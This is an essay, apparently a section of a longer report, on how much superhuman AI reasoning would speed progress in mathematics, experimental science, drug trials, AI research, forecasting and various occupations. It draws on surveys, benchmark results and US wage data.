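Average scores on AI tests can hide the same problem. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an AI scores 100% on nine of them and 10% on the other. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 91%, but the harmonic mean is 53%. Benchmarks usually report the arithmetic mean, which suits an exam better than a project that one failed step can ruin. Jones proposes replacing the largest guess in the model, σ, with a direct estimate for each field, made by varying how well people or AI do each task and measuring the effect on the outcome.

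### Mathematics

Jones expected pure mathematics and software design to gain the most from very capable AI, because nearly all the work in them is thinking. Mathematics has since provided the clearest evidence in any field that the quality of reasoning had been limiting progress.

In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

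Mathematicians had tried these problems for decades or longer with pencils, computers and one another's papers, so they weren't held back by a missing experiment or material. Adding more people of the same ability over several generations hadn't produced an answer, but adding AI did. That comes close to passing the quality test from the first section.

AI results in mathematics are not clean evidence of what better reasoning can do, because AI systems can also make far more attempts than a person. Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A system that tries ten thousand approaches may solve a problem that a better mathematician would have solved in ten. The difference hardly affects the value of the proof, but it matters for predicting which other fields will benefit, because few of them allow ten thousand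 inexpensive attempts.

Mathematical proofs can also be easy to check. The main Poincaré result has a proof in Lean, a computer language whose software checks every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture people care about, but that takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that AI automates work quickly when there are clear criteria for correctness, as with proofs and tested code, whereas strategy and design still need human judgement. Liang also notes that knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct answer is, so a person or machine still has to find the idea.

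After a theorem is proved, people still have to understand the proof. An internal Anthropic model proved in October 2026 that two standard assumptions about the difficulty of computing problems were wrong. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the argument before presenting it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (2026). A clear proof gives other mathematicians methods they can use elsewhere, whereas one that few people can follow only settles its own question. If AI systems do most of the later work too, human understanding may no longer limit the number of new theorems, but it would still limit what people get out of them.

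Choosing problems may become a scarcer skill than solving them. The first AI proofs needed little judgement about what to prove, because mathematicians had agreed for a century that the famous conjectures mattered. Most possible theorems are uninteresting, and even a celebrated one may have little practical effect. The October result lowered the exponent in the running time of one problem from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that change cuts the running time by less than 2%, so the result matters mainly for theory.

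Scientists already use AI to help choose what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When they were working out a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

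Reasoning is still a limit, though. In early December 2026 nobody had settled whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no good approach to it, but his colleague Scott Aaronson thought, after a run of AI results in their field, that a proof was not far off.

### Sciences that need experiments

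Researchers in most other fields have to get their data from the physical world. The best estimate of how much this matters comes from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (Hermle, Jones, Althoff et al., 2026). The study classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, surveyed 528 scientists and used an economic model to estimate how far AI could raise research output on the same budget.

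Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the main results, which the table shows.

| Field | Output with current AI, if everyone used it | Output if AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

Mathematics belongs with computer science in the last column, and biology and materials science belong with chemistry. Researchers in the laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work, such as preparing samples and running instruments. AI can plan that work and interpret the results, but without automated laboratories, people still have to do it.

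Chemistry shows especially clearly that good reasoning does not guarantee fast progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best models already beat the average human expert on a test of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. Yet current AI adds only an estimated 41% to chemistry's output, even assuming every chemist uses it.

These figures are scenarios, and nobody has observed a doubling of output in statistics. The calculation doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, and doing so would lower the gains most in laboratory fields. It also leaves out the quality of the hypotheses, so "15 times" means fifteen times as much research of roughly the present kind. The average project could be worth more if the ideas improve, or less if many of the added projects are mediocre.

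The usage data also has weaknesses. A language model sorted the sessions into 7,262 research tasks. The model chose the right task in 69% of test cases and the right field in 83%, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Hermle and colleagues found that their main correlations barely changed when they kept only the sessions the model was most confident about. The sessions came only from personal accounts, so they may represent large laboratories poorly.

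Still, the pattern of use fits the scenarios. Writing takes 16% of research time but made up 32% of sessions in the ordinary version of Claude, while data collection takes 29% of the time but made up only about 12% of sessions. Physical tasks, which AI can help with least, hardly appeared.

Generating ideas made up 4% of sessions, although the scientists in the survey considered it the most important activity for new discoveries. They may not trust AI's ideas, or they may need only a few good ones. One conversation about a hypothesis can give a scientist a year of work, and writing the code to test it can take a hundred more. The share of sessions is therefore a poor measure of how much the quality of ideas matters.

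### What happens when ideas outnumber experiments

If AI speeds up the thinking in an experimental field, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported a strong need for ways to verify AI's output.

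The hours are self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. Answers about the backlog are less prone to this error, because scientists can see a list of untested ideas getting longer. But perhaps nobody would have bothered to write down some of those ideas before AI made it easy, and a longer list of weak ideas isn't evidence of usefully faster thinking.

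When a laboratory has a backlog of hypotheses, more hypotheses would add little, but better judgement about which to test could still help. Suppose it has 100 hypotheses, of which five are true, and can test twenty a year. If it picks at random, it confirms one a year on average. If better reasoning could rule out half of the false ones in advance, the same twenty tests would confirm almost two.

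The benefit comes entirely from choosing better hypotheses to test, so it depends on whether existing evidence can distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones. A careful reader might notice that a hypothesis contradicts an earlier result. But if nobody has measured the relevant property, the laboratory has to run the test.

Scientists seem to expect AI to help mostly through speed. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, and the reason they gave most often was that AI would finish research tasks faster. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

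### Drug trials

Drug development involves a long thinking stage and an even longer testing stage. If a company needed four years to design a drug and eight to test it in people and get approval, an AI that made the design instant would get the drug to patients in eight years instead of twelve. Liang similarly argues that even if an AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years.

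The first drugs designed this way would arrive four years sooner, but the number of drugs per year might not change. A company runs many projects at once, and the number it finishes depends on how many trials it can pay for and how many patients it can recruit. It could use its savings on design to run more trials, but not to shorten a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years.

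Most drugs that enter trials fail, and better reasoning could help most by raising the success rate. If one drug in ten succeeds, a company that tests 100 drugs gets ten new ones. If better reasoning about the disease raised the success rate to one in five, the company would get twenty from the same number of trials over the same eight years. Jones's model accounts for instant drug design but not for a higher success rate, so it probably understates the value of superhuman reasoning in medicine.

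How far the success rate can rise is much harder to estimate. Drugs often fail because they behave in people in ways that nobody saw in cells or animals, and better reasoning cannot supply the missing measurements. AI models of cells are one attempt to fill this gap by predicting how a cell will respond to a drug without a laboratory experiment. Stanford HAI reports that current versions still need experiments to confirm their predictions. If they become reliable, they will replace some of the slow steps, as Amodei hoped.

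### Is AI research short of thinking or of computing power?

AI research needs no patients and few materials. Researchers write code, train a model and measure how well it does, so they get clear feedback, as mathematicians do. But the experiments run on expensive chips, which makes equipment a major cost, as it is in particle physics.

By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

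At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI may be doing much of the extra work and keeping progress on its old trend. The index is better evidence than an executive's account of what caused the gains, though it can't show how fast progress would have been without AI.

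In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

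A laboratory needs chips both to run experiments and to train the final model. It can find a better algorithm by trying hundreds of ideas on smaller models, then train the final model with modest computing power. Better algorithms could then account for most of the gain while the supply of chips still limits how many ideas the laboratory can try.

Suppose an AI laboratory spends 70% of its research budget on computing power for experiments and 30% on people, and superhuman AI takes over all the people's work at no cost. By Jones's formula, progress becomes about twice as fast if σ = 0.5 and 1.4 times as fast if σ is close to zero. If σ is above 1, good enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and there is no ceiling on the speedup.

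Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. Researchers and computing power substituted for each other easily when the calculation used the total computing power available for research. When it instead used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the newest models, researchers and computing power were strong complements, so extra researchers added little without extra chips.

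Which version is right depends on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a training method that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, a clever researcher with few chips can make a lot of progress. If it often fails at full size, the researcher needs large experiments, which become more expensive with every generation. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to settle the question, and all of it comes from a period when people did the research.

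Better algorithms also let AI researchers do more with the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the chips that train one model of a given ability today could train six such models a year from now. Better reasoning can't enlarge a telescope, so AI research may overcome its equipment limits more easily than astronomy does. But laboratories keep building larger models, which uses up some of the gain.

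Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose an advance doubles the amount of research AI can do, and the next advance needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If total research output also doubles, the next advance takes three quarters as long as the last. But if a shortage of chips limits the increase in output to 40%, the next advance takes about 7% longer, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

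## Where does better reasoning stop helping?

Shortages of chips, patients and laboratory time limit research, but some writers make the stronger claim that reasoning itself has diminishing returns. If they are right, a mind far better than any person's would often reach the same conclusions as a clever person, even if nothing else limited it.

The AI researcher François Chollet made this claim in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a person or machine learns new skills from limited experience, as *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter* explains. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that a given amount of experience can yield only so much skill. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, because work on a nearly round ball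 changes little.

Suppose someone watches ten tosses of a biased coin and sees seven heads. The true chance of heads could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A brilliant statistician can't estimate it much better than a competent one from those ten tosses, but a hundred more tosses would improve both their estimates.

Chollet accepts that smart people haven't quite reached the bound. He also accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. How close people already are to the bound depends on what is limiting them.

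### Missing information, chaos and randomness

*The limit of intelligence is contact with reality* summarizes an essay in which the investor Clifford Sosin stresses missing information. He describes human knowledge as a sparse set of facts and reasoning as what fills the gaps between them. Reasoning can accomplish a lot in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where the rules are consistent and people can check the answers. In biology, materials science and economics, someone has to run the test, because a better reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". But better reasoning can still identify the tests most worth running, as in the example of the laboratory with 100 hypotheses.

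Chaos limits prediction even when the information is nearly complete. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless. If a weather forecast starts with an error of a tenth of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is off by more than six degrees, then it lasts about twelve days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about twenty days, because ten doublings increase an error about a thousandfold.

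Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future are impossible, according to Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*. Scott Alexander thinks nobody knows whether that limit is close to what people can do now. He points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that forecasters can predict the weather six days ahead much better than they could in 1990, and can say whether a big El Niño is likely in six months.

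Randomness would remain even if people had perfect measurements. Physicists can say how likely a radioactive atom is to decay in the next hour, but according to standard quantum theory nothing in the atom determines whether it will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the term "irreducible error" for mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They think this error is high in many kinds of work and that people's error rates are already close to the minimum.

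### The best possible score

Forecasting makes these limits measurable. Researchers usually grade a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an event truly has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster says 70%. The score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. More generally, for a true chance p and a forecast f,

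$$\text{expected Brier score} = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the penalty for getting the chance wrong. A forecaster who says 60% expects a score of 0.22, and one who says 90% expects 0.25. No forecaster, however clever, can expect a score below 0.21, and a fairly good one is already within 0.01 of that.

The example assumes that 70% is the true chance, which forecasters never know. Suppose the event is a government losing a vote, and 70% is the average of two equally common situations. In one, a small party is about to leave the coalition and the chance is 95%. In the other, the party is staying and the chance is 45%. A forecaster who can tell which situation applies has an expected score of about 0.15.

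Better reasoning is enough to lower the score from 0.21 to 0.15 if the party's plans are visible in speeches that other forecasters misread, but if the party has told nobody, only new information can lower it. An error may therefore look irreducible only because nobody has yet worked out how to reduce it.

### AI against expert forecasters

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams.

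In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that leading models did significantly worse at forecasting than a group of experts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That autumn, superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions, led the best models by 0.017 Brier points on the ForecastBench test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that gap equaled about a year of AI progress.

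By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, could no longer tell several AI systems apart from superforecasters on overall accuracy. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

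Metaculus has people and AI systems forecast the same questions, which avoids that problem. The table shows the average score per question of a team of AI forecasting bots against the site's professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
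| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is much smaller than the variation in scores from question to question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also reports that four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. The summer bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the result much worse.

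The prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems have matched the best people but have not clearly passed them. However, the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. AI should level off about here if people are near the limit, and it would also pass through this point if it were going to surpass them. Scores from the next year or two will therefore be much better evidence about the limit than those from 2026.

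### Did the machines reason better?

Part of AI's success at forecasting comes from the amount of research it can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. An AI agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the company that built the agent, used to think that hard-to-quantify judgement mattered more. He now suspects that people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long.

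Some of the success may also come from copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems see the current market price. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens will trade at around 70 cents if bettors think the chance is 70%, so the price works as a forecast. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the number comes from the institute's own earlier work.

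Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026 had reliably beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. A June preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reports that two years of larger models had not increased the information AI forecasts added beyond the price, whereas superforecasters added far more in the one round for which their forecasts were available.

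A system called AIA Forecaster did worse than well-traded markets, but according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, combining its forecast with the market price gave better predictions than the price alone. The system must therefore have picked up something the bettors had missed.

### How much room is left?

Chess players can see every piece and no dice are involved, so they have all the information. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when computers first beat the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give people the advantage again. Computers have since improved so much that they can give up about 2.4 pawns. Top players were evidently far from perfect play, though nobody could have measured how far by comparing them with one another.

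Narayanan and Kapoor name chess as an exception and expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. Mathematics is another large exception, because a well-posed problem contains everything needed to solve it, and AI has now settled problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. But we can't infer much from mathematics about elections, where the relevant facts are scattered, hidden or not yet decided.

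One piece of evidence for a low ceiling in forecasting is a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for American football games and 6% less for films' box office takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can spend on salaries. The markets in that study beat a forecaster who always says 50% by about 0.04 Brier points on sports, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

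Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was in fact going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. The top figure is based on an analogy with chess. He says these are rough guesses, but even 62% is a long way from certainty.

Forecasts of AI progress show that at least some errors can be reduced. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But chance alone wouldn't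 make the errors go in the same direction every year, so a better forecaster could have corrected for them.

Decisions also require a harder kind of forecast. A minister choosing a policy wants to know what would happen with and without it, but only one of those futures takes place. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The institute now tests this kind of forecasting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results. This can show whether AI understands cause and effect, but the game is much simpler than a real country.

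### Three replies from Noah Smith

Smith thinks people may be close to the limit at some kinds of thinking. In his Noahpinion essay, he writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith still expects large gains from AI, mostly for reasons that don't depend on deeper reasoning.

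The first is that people can copy AI. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, but a company can run more AI by building more data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. The gain comes from having more minds, so it would exist even if the AI were no cleverer than an ordinary employee.

Smith also expects AI to gather practical know-how that no single person holds. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. He says even Zeiss's employees don't know exactly how they do it, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. Cameras, gloves and sensors could record these tricks, and AI could suggest improvements for the factory to test. The gain would come from data and many small experiments, so it would depend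 on how quickly a factory can run them.

Smith's other reply comes closer to a case for superhuman reasoning. He suggests that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities that are too complicated for people to state but that AI can use. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules of language with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to say how. Economies or turbulent air might have similar patterns. Chollet thinks groups of people with ordinary tools could use such patterns too, but Smith disagrees because people have to simplify a pattern before they can explain it to one another.

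A system that reaches correct conclusions no person could reach is reasoning better than people do, even if he is right that this ability comes from handling huge amounts of data rather than from intelligence.

Language is weak evidence for cloud laws of this kind, though, because children learn its patterns easily and people use them all the time, even if they can't write them down. A cloud law in economics would have to be a pattern that economists can neither state nor use. Evidence for one would be an AI that kept beating both the best economists and the best statistical models at predicting something like inflation, and Smith doesn't offer such a case.

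## Which kinds of work depend on the quality of thinking, and how much pay goes to them?

Even where reasoning could improve a lot, the value of the improvement depends on how much work relies on reasoning, and few jobs consist of only one kind of work. A lawyer may spend the morning deciding whether a client should accept an offer, where better judgement could be worth a great deal, and the afternoon checking that a filing cites the right pages, where it could be worth almost nothing. Economists who study this question therefore usually split jobs into tasks before they measure anything.

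### How economists split up jobs

Most American studies take their tasks from O\*NET, a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 short statements of what workers do. It groups these into over 2,000 detailed activities, then into 325 broader ones and then into 41 very general ones.

These statements describe the work, but researchers have to decide which tasks a machine could take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane did this for ordinary computers in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules, and they separated mental from manual work. Calculating a payroll is routine mental work, and drilling the same hole in every part on an assembly line is routine manual work. Arguing a case in court and helping a frail patient out of bed are non-routine.

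Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. In American data from 1960 onwards, computerization was associated with less routine work and more non-routine mental work.

Volume usually limits routine tasks, since people already know the method. Some non-routine tasks are limited by thinking and others by volume. A care worker can't wash and dress every patient by the same rule, but the number of patients who get help depends on the hours available and hardly at all on the quality of reasoning. So the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks helps identify work where better thinking adds little, but it is a poor guide to where better thinking adds a lot.

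AI has also blurred the line between the two kinds. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Ordinary software needs written rules, but an AI system can learn from examples to do things that nobody knows how to write rules for.

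### What exposure scores measure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a tool built on a language model would cut the time each task takes by at least half without making the result worse. Human judges and a language model each rated the tasks. An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks that pass this test. About 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

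The test measures whether AI saves time at a fixed quality. If an engineer took two days to choose a design with or without AI, but chose a better one with it, the task would count as unexposed. A clerk's stack of standard letters would count as exposed if AI halved the time it takes, even if nobody was waiting for the letters. A high score therefore means that AI could save time on a job, but it doesn't show whether better thinking would improve the job's output. Eloundou and colleagues warn that technical feasibility does not guarantee a gain in productivity.

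They also found lower scores in jobs that rely heavily on science and critical thinking, and higher scores in those that rely on programming and writing. The scores describe what a model could do in early 2023, so they don't show that AI is of little use for difficult thinking.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that applied the same test with three later models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

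Lund and colleagues point out that judgement, relationships and tacit knowledge matter a great deal in those jobs. A list of tasks also leaves out what connects them, such as knowing which customer to call first. So exposure scores are least reliable for much of the work where the quality of thinking might matter most.

### Where the working week goes

An exposure score is a share of tasks, which can differ greatly from a share of hours. Studies of software developers come closest to showing how much of their working time people in thinking jobs spend thinking.

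*Time Warp* (2025) is a survey of how many hours developers at Microsoft spent on each activity in a typical week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of the time, coding 11%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. The rest went to many smaller activities, such as following security rules, mentoring and learning new tools. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which reviews several such studies, the 484 developers surveyed would have liked to spend 20% of the week coding.

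These are people's own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But a separate study of 5,971 Microsoft developers also concluded that they spend little time on development. The highest figure comes from JetBrains, which sells programming software and reports that developers spend more than 60% of their time on coding, including related activities such as debugging and tidying up old code.

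Much of the gap between 11% and 60% probably comes from differing definitions. Researchers have no agreed rule for which hours count as thinking, so any estimate of the share depends heavily on which hours they include.

Software logs don't rely on workers' memory. In the Microsoft Copilot trial described earlier, logs showed that office workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, or 29% of a 40-hour week. But the time spent on a task doesn't measure how much thinking it requires. A manager might settle the most important question of the month in a two-line email, or spend an hour in a meeting without needing to think.

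Developers also spend some of the week waiting. *Identifying Factors Contributing to Bad Days for Software Developers* (2024) surveyed 214 developers, 131 of whom also let the researchers compare their answers with logs of their work. The possible causes of a bad day included a long wait for the computer to build the program, a slow code review, and meetings that fill more than half the day. Better reasoning by the developer would not shorten any of these, except where clearer code speeds up the review.

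The developers spend 15% of their week debugging and designing new systems, the tasks where reasoning plausibly matters most. Including all of their coding raises the share to 26%. So even in one of the best-paid thinking jobs, hard thinking may take up only a minority of the time.

### Are call centres shrinking?

Employment figures might offer another clue. If a kind of work is limited by volume, cheap AI should let fewer people do the same amount. Call centres are the obvious place to look because their work is repetitive, much of it is in text or speech, and companies want to reduce its cost.

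The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. After growing for more than a decade, the number had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. Revelio Labs says the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

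In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest hubs, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion piece by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, cites these figures from the country's industry association.

Both figures could be right. Companies in rich countries may be moving calls to cheaper countries, and AI may make that easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when they can trade language more easily. An earlier AI feature that translated eBay listings increased exports by 17.5%.

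But Revelio Labs also finds that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT launched, while other office work in those countries has kept growing. Moving work abroad can't explain that. The Philippine figure also includes business services besides call centres, and it comes from an association that wants the industry to look healthy. The 2028 target for the whole outsourcing sector has also fallen, from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects ambitious expectations, and says it doesn't by itself show that AI is reducing employment.

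Headcounts also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers.

Even an accurate headcount doesn't measure how much work got done. The Straits Times piece reports that AI assistance raised the number of customer problems that support agents resolved per hour by 15%. If every agent improved by that much and customers called as often as before, companies would need 13% fewer agents. If the number of agents fell by only 5.3% instead, they would be handling about 9% more calls. But the same fall could occur if few agents used AI and customers called less.

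The Alibaba trial, in which better conversations did not resolve more problems, is better evidence about what limits this work.

### Eleven kinds of work

The table compares call centres with ten other kinds of work. Total pay is the number of jobs multiplied by average annual pay, using American figures for May 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The occupation in brackets represents the whole kind of work. Where the evidence is "reasoning only", the limit follows from what the job involves, and no trial supports it.

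| Kind of work | Total pay | Main limit | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres (customer service representatives) | $121 billion | Volume | Better conversations at Alibaba did not resolve more problems | Fairly firm |
| Claims processing (claims adjusters, examiners and investigators) | $26 billion | Volume | Policy terms settle simple claims, while disputed ones need judgement | Reasoning only |
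| Transport (heavy truck drivers) | $123 billion | Physical and waiting | Deliveries depend on distance, speed and loading time | Reasoning only, but hard to dispute |
| Care (home health and personal care aides) | $156 billion | Volume | An aide can usually help only one person at a time | Reasoning only, but hard to dispute |
| Construction (all construction and extraction workers) | $420 billion | Physical and waiting | Concrete has to set, and one trade waits for another | Reasoning only |
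| Project management (project management specialists) | $118 billion | Coordination | Office workers with AI saved time on email but not in meetings | Indirect |
| Software (software developers) | $250 billion | Checking, which is part volume and part coordination | Large gains in code led to much smaller gains in finished software | Firm, but tools are changing fast |
| Law (lawyers) | $140 billion | Quality of thinking in difficult cases, volume in the rest | AI tools improved legal work in a trial, but some courts require manual checks | Weak on how the work divides |
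| Medicine (physicians) | $209 billion | Quality of thinking in difficult diagnoses, volume in the rest | Output varies widely between people in complex jobs, but counts of patients miss the value of a correct diagnosis | Weak |
| Drug development (medical scientists) | $20 billion | Waiting for trials, and quality of thinking in choosing what to test | Trials take years, and most drugs that enter them fail | Firm on waiting, weak on choosing |
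| Mathematics (mathematicians) | $0.3 billion | Quality of thinking | AI settled problems that had resisted people for more than a century | Firm |

Some of the occupations are only an approximate match. Many medical scientists don't work on drugs, and most research mathematicians work at universities, where the statistics count them as teachers. Adding all 47,670 university teachers of mathematics would raise the figure in the last row to about $4.6 billion.

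Sorting work by its main limit also hides variety. Builders have to wait for concrete, but a good site manager can schedule the work so that electricians and plasterers don't wait for each other. Supervisors of construction and extraction workers earn $86,450 on average, against $62,880 for workers in the building trades. Employers evidently think planning and oversight are worth paying for, even in work that depends mostly on materials and manual labor.

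Mathematics is the clearest case of work that depends on the quality of thinking, and it employs very few people. Home care aides as a group earn almost 600 times as much as mathematicians as a group. Progress in mathematics, where AI's reasoning has been most impressive, therefore affects only a tiny part of what employers spend on labour. Pay understates the value of mathematics, though, because anyone can use a theorem without paying for it.

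### The share of pay

To estimate how much pay across the whole economy depends on the quality of thinking, we count an hour of work if a better thinker with the same time and information would produce a clearly more valuable result, and if the improvement would reach the finished work. A nurse's time counts when spent working out why a patient is getting worse, but not when spent giving that patient a scheduled dose, although that takes training and care.

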